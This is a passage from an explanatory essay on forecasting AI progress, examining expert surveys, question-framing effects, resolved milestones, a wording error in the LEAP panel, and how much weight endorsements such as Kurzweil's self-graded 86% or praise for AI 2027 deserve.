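A response rate of 15% biases the results only if the people who reply expect different things from those who don't. According to Grace's *FAQ* on the survey's methods, the 2023 invitation gave the topic only as "the future of AI progress", which made it harder for people to opt in because of strong views on AI risk. AI Impacts also offered $50 for a reply.

The people who replied to the 2016 survey had spent an average of 8.6 years in the field, compared with 11.1 for a sample of those who hadn't replied. This probably had little effect on the results, since seniority didn't predict anyone's dates. Forecasts did vary with where people had taken their first degree. Those who had studied in Asia expected machines to do every task in 30 years, while those who had studied in North America expected it to take 74. By 2023 the Asian group's date was only 11 years earlier than everyone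 else's. Members of that group were also somewhat less likely to reply that year, so a survey with no missing replies might have produced a slightly earlier date.

A higher response rate doesn't correct a bias in who is invited to take a survey. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may contain too many researchers who are optimistic about their field. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, questioned four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013, and their overall median estimate was 2040. Walsh (2017), in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment*, notes that the group working specifically on general intelligence was the keenest to take part and might be expected to predict early dates.

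The respondents' technical field seems to matter less. Walsh's median was 2061 for AI experts and 2065 for roboticists, close to the 2016 result for machine learning researchers.

### Asking for a year or asking for a probability

AI Impacts randomly splits respondents into two groups. One group gets probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and fills in the number of years for each. The other gets numbers of years (10, 20 and 40 for the main question) and fills in the probabilities. Both groups are describing the same curve of probability over time, so a person with settled beliefs would give consistent answers either way.

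In 2023, survey respondents who filled in years put a 50% chance 17 years away, in about 2040, while those who filled in probabilities put it 34 years away, in about 2057.

This 17-year gap is larger than the 13-year drop in the headline date between 2022 and 2023. The drop was still real, because AI Impacts used the same mixture of questions in both rounds, and even the later of the two 2023 answers was earlier than the combined 2022 answer. But anyone comparing surveys by different organisations could mistake a difference in question format for a change of opinion. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight.

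### All tasks or all occupations

The second framing effect, from asking about occupations instead of tasks, is far larger. The 2023 respondents gave machines an even chance of being able to do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116. That 69-year gap is more than five times the 13 years by which the task forecast moved between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The gap was 77 years in 2016 and 104 in 2022.

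An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation could be left. The date for "every task" should therefore be the later of the two, or about the same as the other, but the order is roughly the reverse. The group's answers can't both be right, although no one contradicted themselves, because different people answered the two questions.

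Respondents in 2016 expected machines to do every task in 45 years, but to replace AI researchers only in 80 to 124 years, depending on where the respondents had studied. This is an even odder result, because an AI researcher's work consists of tasks.

Grace and colleagues suggest several reasons why answers about tasks and occupations differ, but they don't know the cause. Only the question about tasks tells people to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about occupations first consider four specific jobs and name one they expect to be among the last to be automated, which may make them think of obstacles. Some respondents may also have estimated when employers would adopt the machines, despite the instructions.

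The jobs they named suggest that thinking about examples doesn't necessarily help. The most common category, ahead of healthcare and management, was "Computer and Mathematical", with 91 answers. AI has since advanced fastest in those areas.

### Milestones that have already arrived or failed to

The surveys also ask about narrower tasks, and some of these now have clear outcomes. The predicted date for each task is the date by which respondents collectively saw an even chance that AI could do it.

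| Milestone | Survey | Predicted | Outcome | Prediction was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best people at new levels of *Angry Birds* | 2016 | 2019 | No program had done it by then | Too early |
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | Early 2020 | The program Pluribus beat top professionals in 2019 | About right |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop worker | 2016 | Early 2022 | No robot could match a worker's speed by then | Too early |
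| Write a history essay that earns high marks at school | 2016 | Early 2026 | GPT-4 could do this in 2023 | About 3 years too late |
| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | In 2025 a DeepSeek model scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best person scored 90 | About 24 years too late |
| Solve a long-standing problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize Problem | 2023 | 2050 | OpenAI's agents solved one in 2026 | About 24 years too late |

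The last milestone requires AI to work "without more input from humans", so the help from OpenAI's staff could disqualify the proof. But Todd reports that AI had solved hundreds more open problems by October 2026, so even on a stricter reading, the milestone is unlikely to be met much later.

Respondents underestimated progress in writing and mathematics and overestimated it in handling objects. The predictions that were wrong by far the most were too late. However, a check in 2026 can show that a prediction for 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. Of the three predictions with dates up to 2022, two were too early and none was much too late.

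The mixture of errors matters because high-level machine intelligence requires machines that can do *every* task, so its arrival date depends on the last task they master. If AI masters mathematics 24 years earlier than forecast but robots still fold laundry slowly, that date may not move at all. Still, AI that is good at mathematics and programming could help build better robots, so the early successes are some evidence for an earlier date.

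Later forecasts of purely intellectual tasks have also underestimated the pace of progress. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert on its panel in late 2025 expected AI to solve 33% of a set of hard programming problems by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. It solved 5 of 15 problems, so one more or one fewer would have changed its score by nearly seven percentage points. The AI Digest respondents, whose forecasts Epoch AI checked, predicted benchmark results more accurately, but many of them already expected rapid progress.

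### Is AI always 20 years away?

People often dismiss these dates by saying that experts have always thought AI was about 20 years away. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala found some support for this in 95 dated predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. More than a third named a date 15 to 25 years ahead.

Nearly two-thirds named some other date. Published predictions are also a biased sample, because someone who expects AI in 150 years has little reason to write an article about it. Surveys reduce this problem by asking everyone on a list.

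Armstrong and Sotala also reported, because of a spreadsheet mistake, that experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found the mistake, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed that the result was wrong. The correction removes a reason to think that expertise added nothing, but it doesn't show that the experts' dates are better, since two groups can disagree and both be wrong.

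The surveys allow a more direct test of the joke that AI always stays the same number of years away. If that were true, the predicted date would become one year later every year. The date in the 2016 survey was 2061, which was 45 years away, so the date in the 2023 survey should have been 2068. It was 2047, which was 24 years away. Grace (2022) had already made this point about the second survey in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?*, where the date had hardly moved but was about eight years closer.

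The median forecast for advanced AI stayed about the same for six years and then moved much earlier. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) cites a separate 2019 survey of machine learning researchers with a median of 2060. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) cautions that the 2019 survey changed the wording and the definition, but its result is consistent with a stable forecast over that period. ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out between the 2022 and 2023 survey rounds. *Futures with Digital Minds* also reports that the Metaculus median for the first general AI system went from 2055 in January 2022 (33 years away) to 2033 in June 2025 (8 years away).

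### The expert panel's median of 2050

More recently, in spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90% of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by the standards of 2025, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks. The system must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human work.

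The median expert expected this in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expected it earlier, in 2047, whereas in the 2022 persuasion tournament the experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters.

But 2050 is a conditional forecast. The institute first asked how likely AGI was to arrive before 2100, and then when it would arrive if it did. The median answer to the first question was 80% in both groups. Combining the experts' two medians gives a rough overall forecast:

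chance of AGI by 2050 = 0.8 × 0.5 = 40%

To reach an overall chance of 50%, the conditional chance has to be 0.5 ÷ 0.8, or 62.5%. That is halfway between the 50% given for 2050 and the 75% given for 2065, so the ordinary median would be around 2057. (Multiplying medians from two questions is only approximate, because the person who gave the median answer to one may not have given the median answer to the other.) A headline that experts "expect AGI by 2050" is therefore about seven years too early.

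The definition is also demanding in that even one occupation can delay AGI if AI can't reach the standard in it, perhaps because clients insist on talking to a person. The experts could therefore expect AI to manage eight-hour software tasks 20 years before AGI without contradicting themselves.

AGI counts as having arrived only when more than half of the panel's own members agree that it exists. Someone who expects the technology in 2040, but expects the panel to argue until 2045 about which occupations count, would therefore have to answer 2045.

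### The wording error in an earlier wave

An earlier LEAP question shows the trouble this kind of judging can cause. LEAP's first report said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that by 2030 the world would most closely match a scenario of "rapid" AI progress. The blogger titotal points out in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey* that the experts had instead estimated what percentage of the panel would *choose* "rapid" at the end of 2030. A footnote described a third question, about the probability that the panel would choose "rapid".

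Even someone who reasons perfectly would give these questions different answers. In titotal's example, an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert expects 49 of the 57 panellists to choose "rapid" if progress is rapid and 13 to choose it if it isn't.

expected share = (0.23 × 49 + 0.77 × 13) ÷ 57 = 37%

(The post gives 35% because it rounds the figures differently.) The institute scores this question by squared error, so the expert's best answer is 37%, even though the expert believes the probability is 23%. A reported answer of 23% could therefore come from someone who thinks rapid progress is very unlikely, or from someone who ignored the instructions and stated their own belief.

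Some people probably did ignore them. The question was three and a half pages long, most of which described the scenarios, and one superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading it.

Yarrow Bouchard spotted the error first, and titotal worked out the details and took them to the Forecasting Research Institute, which corrected three passages in the report. The main one now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose the rapid scenario. The comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP* record the same change there. The new wording describes the question accurately, but the 23% remains hard to interpret because it is still unclear which question each person had in mind.

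Ezra Karger replied for the institute that each of the report's five main findings had several other pieces of evidence behind it. The institute also had a good reason for asking about the panel: votes can be counted, so the forecasts can be scored even if people disagree in 2030 about whether progress was "rapid". titotal suggests asking people directly for their own probability and adding a separate question that can be scored. That would make the survey a little longer, but it would have prevented the confusion.

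Bouchard has another objection, which the correction doesn't address. Even the slowest of the three scenarios included household robots that could make coffee and unload a dishwasher in some homes by 2030. Someone who expected less had no suitable option, and seeing three ambitious futures may have made the middle one look moderate.

The spring 2026 question about AGI is clearer, because respondents estimate the probability of one event, a majority vote by the panel. Their answers still combine a belief about AI with a belief about the panel. A footnote in the institute's article describes the milestone differently, as beating the best people at most non-physical work, so anyone quoting 2050 should check which definition it refers to.

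### What a survey date is good for

A survey median is good evidence about what researchers think. The 2023 survey refutes both the claim that no serious researcher expects human-level AI this century and the claim that researchers agree on a date. Grace recommends treating the forecasts as rough estimates, and argues that the alternative is usually the decision-maker's unstated guess.

The median is much weaker evidence about when advanced AI will arrive. Asking about "occupations" instead of "tasks" is enough to move the median from 2047 to 2116, and a school system choosing what to teach for the next 30 years would plan differently for those two dates.

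The early part of the curve is often more useful than its middle. In 2023 the forecast reached a 10% chance in 2027 for all tasks and in 2037 for all occupations. Those dates are 10 years apart, while the medians are 69 years apart, though the two gaps are about equally large as multiples of the time remaining. The 10% date for all tasks also stayed between 2025 and 2029 through three rounds of the survey. Many precautions are worth taking at a probability of around 10%, like the safeguards that the company in the earlier example had to have ready by the time the risk reached 9%. Someone deciding on such precautions can use the survey without choosing which median to believe, though 2027 is still only a rough guess.

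Surveys can give dates that seem to conflict because they define the milestone differently. Müller and Bostrom's respondents said 2040 partly because their machine only had to do *most* professions as well as a *typical* person. In the 2016 survey, the machines had to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, and the date was 21 years later. For a reader who cares about office jobs, LEAP's non-physical definition may fit better than either of these.

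Revisions are also informative, because a predicted date should drift later if respondents learn nothing new. Respondents in 2016 gave machines a 10% chance of doing every task by 2025. Each year that passes without this happening rules out some of the early dates, which makes the median later. When the median moves 13 years earlier instead, respondents must have seen something that changed their minds. LEAP provides a cleaner comparison, because it can follow the same people. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the share of its experts who thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the century" in 2040, as important as electricity, rose from 38% to 53%.

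A run of revisions in one direction suggests that people have been reacting too slowly, since forecasters who used all their information wouldn't move in a direction that others could predict. Choosing an earlier date in anticipation of the next revision would have worked after 2022, but the dates for individual questions can move later. In 2023 respondents expected 11 of the 32 repeated tasks later than the previous group had. AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers again in December 2024. Their median date for solving a famous mathematical problem was about 2054, four years later than in the previous round, according to Todd, but OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes proof 21 months after the survey.

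## How much an endorsement adds to a prediction

Most people hear about a prediction because someone they respect has endorsed it. The endorsement is evidence for the prediction only if that person would have been less likely to endorse a wrong one. As with any other evidence, its strength depends on the likelihood ratio. Suppose a famous scientist endorses 60% of the predictions that turn out to be right and 50% of those that turn out to be wrong. The likelihood ratio is 60/50, or 1.2, so a reader who gave a prediction a 20% chance of being right should raise that to 23% after learning of the scientist's endorsement.

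Readers often give praise more weight than that, partly because they mistake other qualities for accuracy.

### Confident advisers

Price and Stone (2004), in *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, ran three experiments in which college students compared two fictional financial advisers, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident. Each adviser stated the chance that various stocks would rise. According to Wake Forest University's *WFU study finds preference for overconfident financial advisors* (2001), the advisers judged 24 stocks and got the same number right, but two-thirds of the students said they would rather hire the overconfident one. The students thought this adviser knew more. In the third experiment, an adviser's confidence also affected how many stocks the students thought the adviser had judged correctly.

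Price and Stone call this the confidence heuristic. It can lead people to prefer the worse forecaster. Suppose both advisers pick the right direction for 15 of the 24 stocks, but the cautious one always says 65% and the confident one always says 90%. Their Brier scores are 0.24 and 0.31, where lower is better. The confident adviser does worse than someone who says 50% every time, who would score 0.25.

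*When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* found that reflective thinkers considered moderately confident advisers more expert than highly confident ones. Advisers could also seem more expert by varying their confidence from one prediction to the next. Varied confidence is a more sensible sign of expertise, because a forecaster who can tell likely events from unlikely ones has to give them different probabilities. But anyone can vary their probabilities, so a reader still has to check them against what happened.

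### Famous experts

For *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock collected about 28,000 predictions from some 280 experts. Colvin (2006), in *Ditch the 'Experts'*, sums up one finding as "The more famous the experts, the worse they performed." Menand, in *Everybody's an Expert*, quotes Tetlock himself as saying that experts "in demand" were more overconfident than their obscure colleagues.

An expert's fame is a poor guide to how that person thinks. In *Expert political judgment*, Tetlock (2006) reports that people who tended to weigh both sides of a question were less overconfident (a correlation of 0.37) and less famous (0.28). A correlation of 0.28 accounts for only about 8% of the variation.

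Gardner and Tetlock (2011), in *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance*, say that the better and worse forecasters differed in their style of thinking. The worse forecasters applied one favourite tool to every subject and often called events certain or impossible. The better ones drew on many sources and were comfortable saying "maybe". Colvin calls fame the one consistent difference, but Gardner and Tetlock's account is probably better, since Tetlock ran the study. Fame probably matters mostly because the media prefer the worse forecasters' style. Tetlock told Knowledge at Wharton that diffidence is the wrong strategy for an expert who wants media attention. He also thinks overconfident people may be more likely to seek it.

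So fame alone is no reason to believe a forecast, but it is only a weak reason to doubt one.

### When a great success is a bad sign

Many forecasters owe their reputation to one surprising prediction that came true. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) argues that such a success can be a sign of poor judgement. Denrell and Fang derived this from a mathematical model of forecasting, then compared it with two laboratory experiments and forecasts from *The Wall Street Journal*.

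The real forecasts covered three years of quarterly predictions for interest rates and inflation, according to Warwick Business School's *those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*. One analyst correctly predicted six unusual events, more than anyone else. *"Experts" Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky* (Denrell, 2013) explains that the same analyst had the worst overall record. The analyst's forecasts missed by 41.5% on average, compared with 17.4% for the others.

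Another forecaster, Sung Won Sohn, correctly predicted high inflation when most others expected it to be low. He credited a visit to a Californian company that couldn't keep up with demand for its $250 jeans. In the two previous periods, he had ranked 43rd and 49th out of 55.

Fang's explanation, in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball*, is that extreme events are rare, so people who consider all the evidence seldom predict them, while people who overreact to a single clue predict them often and are sometimes right.

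An invented example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose 10% of forecasters are reckless. They predict a crash in a quarter of periods, and 8% of those predictions are right, so they correctly predict a crash in 2% of periods. The other 90% are careful. They predict a crash in 1% of periods, and half of those predictions are right, so they correctly predict a crash in 0.5% of periods. A forecaster who has correctly predicted one crash has a 31% chance of being reckless, up from 10%. After two correct predictions, the chance is 64%.

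A successful bold prediction about technology can be evidence of the predictor's competence, although Denrell concludes that successful bold predictions are no evidence of it. Professional economists forecasting next quarter's inflation share most of their data, so an unusual forecast is often an overreaction. In other fields the common view can be badly wrong, as it was about AI and the Mathematical Olympiad. Someone who had given AI a 60% chance of winning gold by 2025 would have been bold and also better informed.

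Counting false alarms helps distinguish a skilled forecaster from someone who predicts a crash every quarter, who would get a perfect score if judged only on the crashes that happened. Kokotajlo's 2021 essay is better evidence than Sohn's inflation forecast because it contains many claims, so readers can count its misses as well as its hits.

### How many people would succeed by luck

Even a forecaster with no bad habits can have a perfect record by chance. In 2010 an octopus named Paul correctly picked the winners of eight World Cup matches. Gardner, in *what we can learn from paul the octopus*, points out that the chance of calling eight coin tosses correctly is 1 in 256, and that thousands of pundits also made predictions about the tournament. If 1,000 of them had tossed coins, we would expect about four to get all eight right, with a 98% chance of at least one doing so.

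Gardner compares this with Bill Miller, a fund manager who beat the US stock market 15 years in a row. If a manager has an even chance of beating the market each year, the odds against such a run are about 33,000 to 1. But among 5,000 such managers, there is a 14% chance that at least one would do it over a given 15 years. The chance of a run that people would notice is higher, because it could start in any year.

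In a fair test, the forecaster is chosen first and then judged on predictions made afterwards. Superforecasters passed such a test by continuing to outperform other forecasters in later years. Most people who become famous for a single prediction are never tested this way.

### Ten endorsers can be worth fewer than two

Several endorsements seem stronger than one, but how much stronger depends on whether the endorsers make different mistakes. Suppose n people each estimate when something will happen. Their errors have the same variance, σ², and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The error of their average then has this variance:

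σ² × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) ÷ n

For m independent people, the variance would be σ² ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent people that the group is worth:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten endorsers whose errors correlate at 0.5 provide about as much information as 1.8 independent ones (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5)). If each person's date is typically wrong by six years, the average of ten independent dates will typically be wrong by about two years, but the average of these ten will typically be wrong by about four and a half.

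| Correlation between errors | 10 endorsers are worth | 100 endorsers are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The effective number of independent endorsers can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ, so at a correlation of 0.5, a crowd of any size counts as no more than two independent people. Even at a correlation of 0.1, 100 endorsers count as fewer than ten.

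The formula is for numerical estimates, so it is only a rough guide to the value of endorsements. Nobody can measure ρ for a single prediction, but a reader can look for signs that it is high, such as endorsers who work for the same few companies, rely on the same chart, or have read one another. If they are all repeating one document, ρ is 1, and ten endorsements are worth no more than that document.

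### Ray Kurzweil's 86%

Kurzweil's 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* contained, by his count, 147 predictions for 2009. In *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010), he graded 115 as entirely correct, 12 as "essentially correct", 17 as partly correct and 3 as wrong. Counting the "essentially correct" ones as successes gives a success rate of 86%.

Other people spread the figure. Luu quotes the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis, who called it "a stunning 86% accuracy rate". A post on the Lifeboat Foundation's website, looking ahead to 2013, contains almost the same sentence, including the phrase "fully 115 of them", so the two probably share a source. In Hinesight's blog post *more on technological forecasting accuracy*, another futurist judged Kurzweil's grades "essentially sound". The same futurist had graded his own forecasts and found 88% correct or essentially correct.

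These repetitions add almost no evidence, because all of them rely on Kurzweil's own grades. Diamandis and the Lifeboat post also exaggerate the claim by saying Kurzweil had made the 147 predictions "since the 1990s", although all of them came from one book and were about one year. The article Luu cites uses the doubtful score to support a different prediction in its headline, that the "singularity", when machine intelligence transforms civilisation, would happen by 2029.

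That article linked to Wikipedia's list of Kurzweil's predictions as its evidence. Luu graded the version of the list from when the article came out and got 7% accuracy.

Stuart Armstrong, who had also studied old predictions of human-level AI, asked volunteers from two online forums to grade the book's predictions. Eighteen people offered to help and nine did, each working through the predictions in a random order, according to *Assessing Kurzweil* (Armstrong, 2013). Another group graded the predictions through a website called Youtopia. The table gives their results from that paper alongside the other two scores.

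| Grader | Material | What counted as right | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 predictions for 2009 | Correct, or likely to be correct within a couple of years | 86% |
| Nine volunteers | The same book, split into 172 statements | "True" or "weakly true" | 42% |
| Youtopia volunteers | The same book | "True" or "weakly true" | 30% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | Correct on a strict reading | 7% |

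Kurzweil's generosity about dates explains little of the gap, because his score is still 78% without the 12 "essentially correct" predictions. He defends that category by citing his bet that by 2029 a computer would pass the Turing test, which requires it to pass for a human in conversation. If one didn't pass until 2033, he would lose the bet, but he argues that his vision would still have been essentially correct. That is partly fair, since the 30% rule that Fye and Mullins used would also accept a ten-year forecast that came true three years late. But in 2010 Kurzweil was giving himself credit for things he only expected to happen soon, so part of his score depended on new forecasts.

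Most of the difference comes from how he interpreted the wording of his predictions. He had predicted that personal computers would be "commonly embedded in clothing and jewelry" such as rings and earrings. He marked this correct, partly because people clipped iPods to their clothes and could buy a jacket with 18 pockets for gadgets. When he judged his prediction that people would typically have at least a dozen computers on and around their bodies, he counted a desk printer and suggested that a chip with several cores was several computers.

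A prediction read this loosely can already be true when it is made. In 2005 Kurzweil said that computers would disappear by 2010. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* points out that if smartphones count as computers disappearing, this had already happened when he spoke, and many people in his audience may have had one in their pocket.

A forecaster's score also depends on how graders divide the text into statements. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. This became two statements in Armstrong's list, and one volunteer marked the first false and the second true. Those marks give the sentence a score of 50%, even though its only ambitious claim was wrong. Splitting can also lower a forecaster's score when several statements depend on one that turns out to be false.

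Of these rules, Kurzweil's is the least useful for judging his accuracy, though others can see the problem because he published his reasoning. Luu's grading clearly shows that the cited list doesn't support the claim of 86% accuracy. It is less useful for estimating Kurzweil's accuracy in general, because it is one person's strict reading of predictions that Wikipedia's editors selected.

The volunteers' scores are the best available, because the volunteers had no reputation at stake and could answer "cannot decide", which they did slightly more than 10% of the time. But some may not have known which products were already on sale, and the two groups' scores differed by 12 percentage points. Armstrong thinks even 30% is much better than chance, but a reply in the comments calls this a "subjective impression", because nobody can establish a base rate for such varied claims. Kurzweil's longer-range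 predictions did worse. The 34 volunteers who later graded the book's claims about 2019 marked about half of them simply false.

Kurzweil probably got about a third of his ten-year predictions right, and that estimate is more reliable than the 86% figure, however many people repeat it.

### What people endorsed in *AI 2027*

Praise for a scenario is especially easy to misread because a scenario contains dates, claims about mechanisms and a story, and someone can admire one without believing the others. The table sorts some of the best-known reactions to *AI 2027* by what they support.

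| Who | What they said or did | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning AI researcher | Recommended it, adding that "nobody has a crystal ball" | The value of reading it |
| JD Vance, the US vice-president | Told the columnist Ross Douthat that he had "actually read the paper" | Only that he had read it |
| The scenario's website | Described Kokotajlo's earlier AI predictions as having "held up well" | The authors' record |
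| Todd | Ranked it among the most accurate recent forecasts | The authors' record |
| FutureSearch | Found an "unnerving number of parallels" with events | Partly the mechanism, such as coding skill leading to hacking skill |
| Mowshowitz | Put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% | A date, but for the authors' forecast of November 2026 |

Bengio is the most prominent endorser of *AI 2027*, and he said explicitly that he recommended it because such scenarios could help people notice important questions. Someone who expected superintelligence in 2040 could recommend it for the same reason, so his endorsement is very weak evidence for the date, with a likelihood ratio close to 1. "A Turing Award winner recommends *AI 2027*" is true, but many readers will take it to mean that he expects the story to happen in 2027.

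Vance's remark shows that a powerful reader is interested in the forecast, which matters to anyone predicting government policy, but it doesn't make the forecast more likely to be right. People in authority also use forecasts they don't believe. During the Second World War, the economist Kenneth Arrow found that the army's month-ahead weather forecasts were worthless. Gardner and Tetlock report that he was told the general knew this but "needs them for planning purposes".

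The endorsements of the authors' record carry more weight but are less independent than they look. The website belongs to the authors, FutureSearch had worked with them, and Todd relied partly on their figures. None of the six supports 2027 as the year for superintelligence.

### When an insider knows something

Sometimes an endorser has information that nobody else has. This may have been true of Demis Hassabis when he said that a solution to a Millennium Prize problem was a year and a half away, a remark that shaped Mayland's forecast. Mayland told FRI that Hassabis said this at the start of 2025, and that later press coverage suggested the problem was Navier–Stokes. Mayland described his task as judging "whether the CEO of Google DeepMind is a serious person or not".

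A year and a half from the start of 2025 is mid-2026, and OpenAI produced a solution to Navier–Stokes that September. The timing was off by only about two months, and the press may have identified the right problem. Hassabis was wrong if he was predicting a success for his own company, but if he meant that the problem was within AI's reach, he was nearly right about the date when few others were.

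In Mayland's paraphrase, Hassabis said "might". A speaker who says that something might happen is right whether or not it happens, so anyone who wants to give Hassabis credit would need to start from a recording or transcript of the original remark.

Other executives have made dated claims that failed, although they knew their own companies just as well.

| Claim | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|
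| Elon Musk, April 2019: Tesla will have more than a million robotaxis on the road | End of 2020 | Tesla began a small service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car |
| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single person | End of 2025 | People were still better than AI at many kinds of work |
| Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will be writing 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Not true of the software industry, though Amodei later said it was true inside Anthropic |

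These are famous failures, so they can't show how often executives are wrong, but they suggest where inside knowledge is useful. Amodei could see how his own engineers worked but had no special knowledge of how quickly a bank or a carmaker would change. Hassabis was talking about research, where researchers may know about a promising method months before they publish it. An executive's predicted date for a result in the company's own laboratory therefore deserves more weight than a predicted date for when everyone else will use it.

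Executives also benefit from predicting early dates, which attract investors and staff. An executive might well give an optimistic date even without inside information, though the date could still be right.

### Questions to ask of an endorsement

A reader who heard the Hassabis remark in early 2025 could have put these questions to it.

| Question | Answer for the remark |
|---|---|
| Which part of the prediction does it support? | That a solution is possible soon, with a rough date but no probability |
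| What does the speaker know that others don't? | Probably the state of DeepMind's unpublished mathematics |
| Would the speaker have said it anyway? | Perhaps, because it makes the company look good |
| Do other endorsements have the same source? | Yes, if they come from people who heard the remark |
| How have all the speaker's other dated claims turned out? | Someone would need to list them, including the forgotten ones |
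| What would show that it was wrong? | Nothing clear, if the word was "might" |

Given those answers, the remark deserved some weight, but not much. If the remark is why Mayland gave 40% for 2030 instead of the panel's 20%, he was treating it as 2.7 times as likely in a world where a solution was coming by then as in one where it wasn't. That ratio seems about right for a well-placed speaker with a motive to exaggerate.
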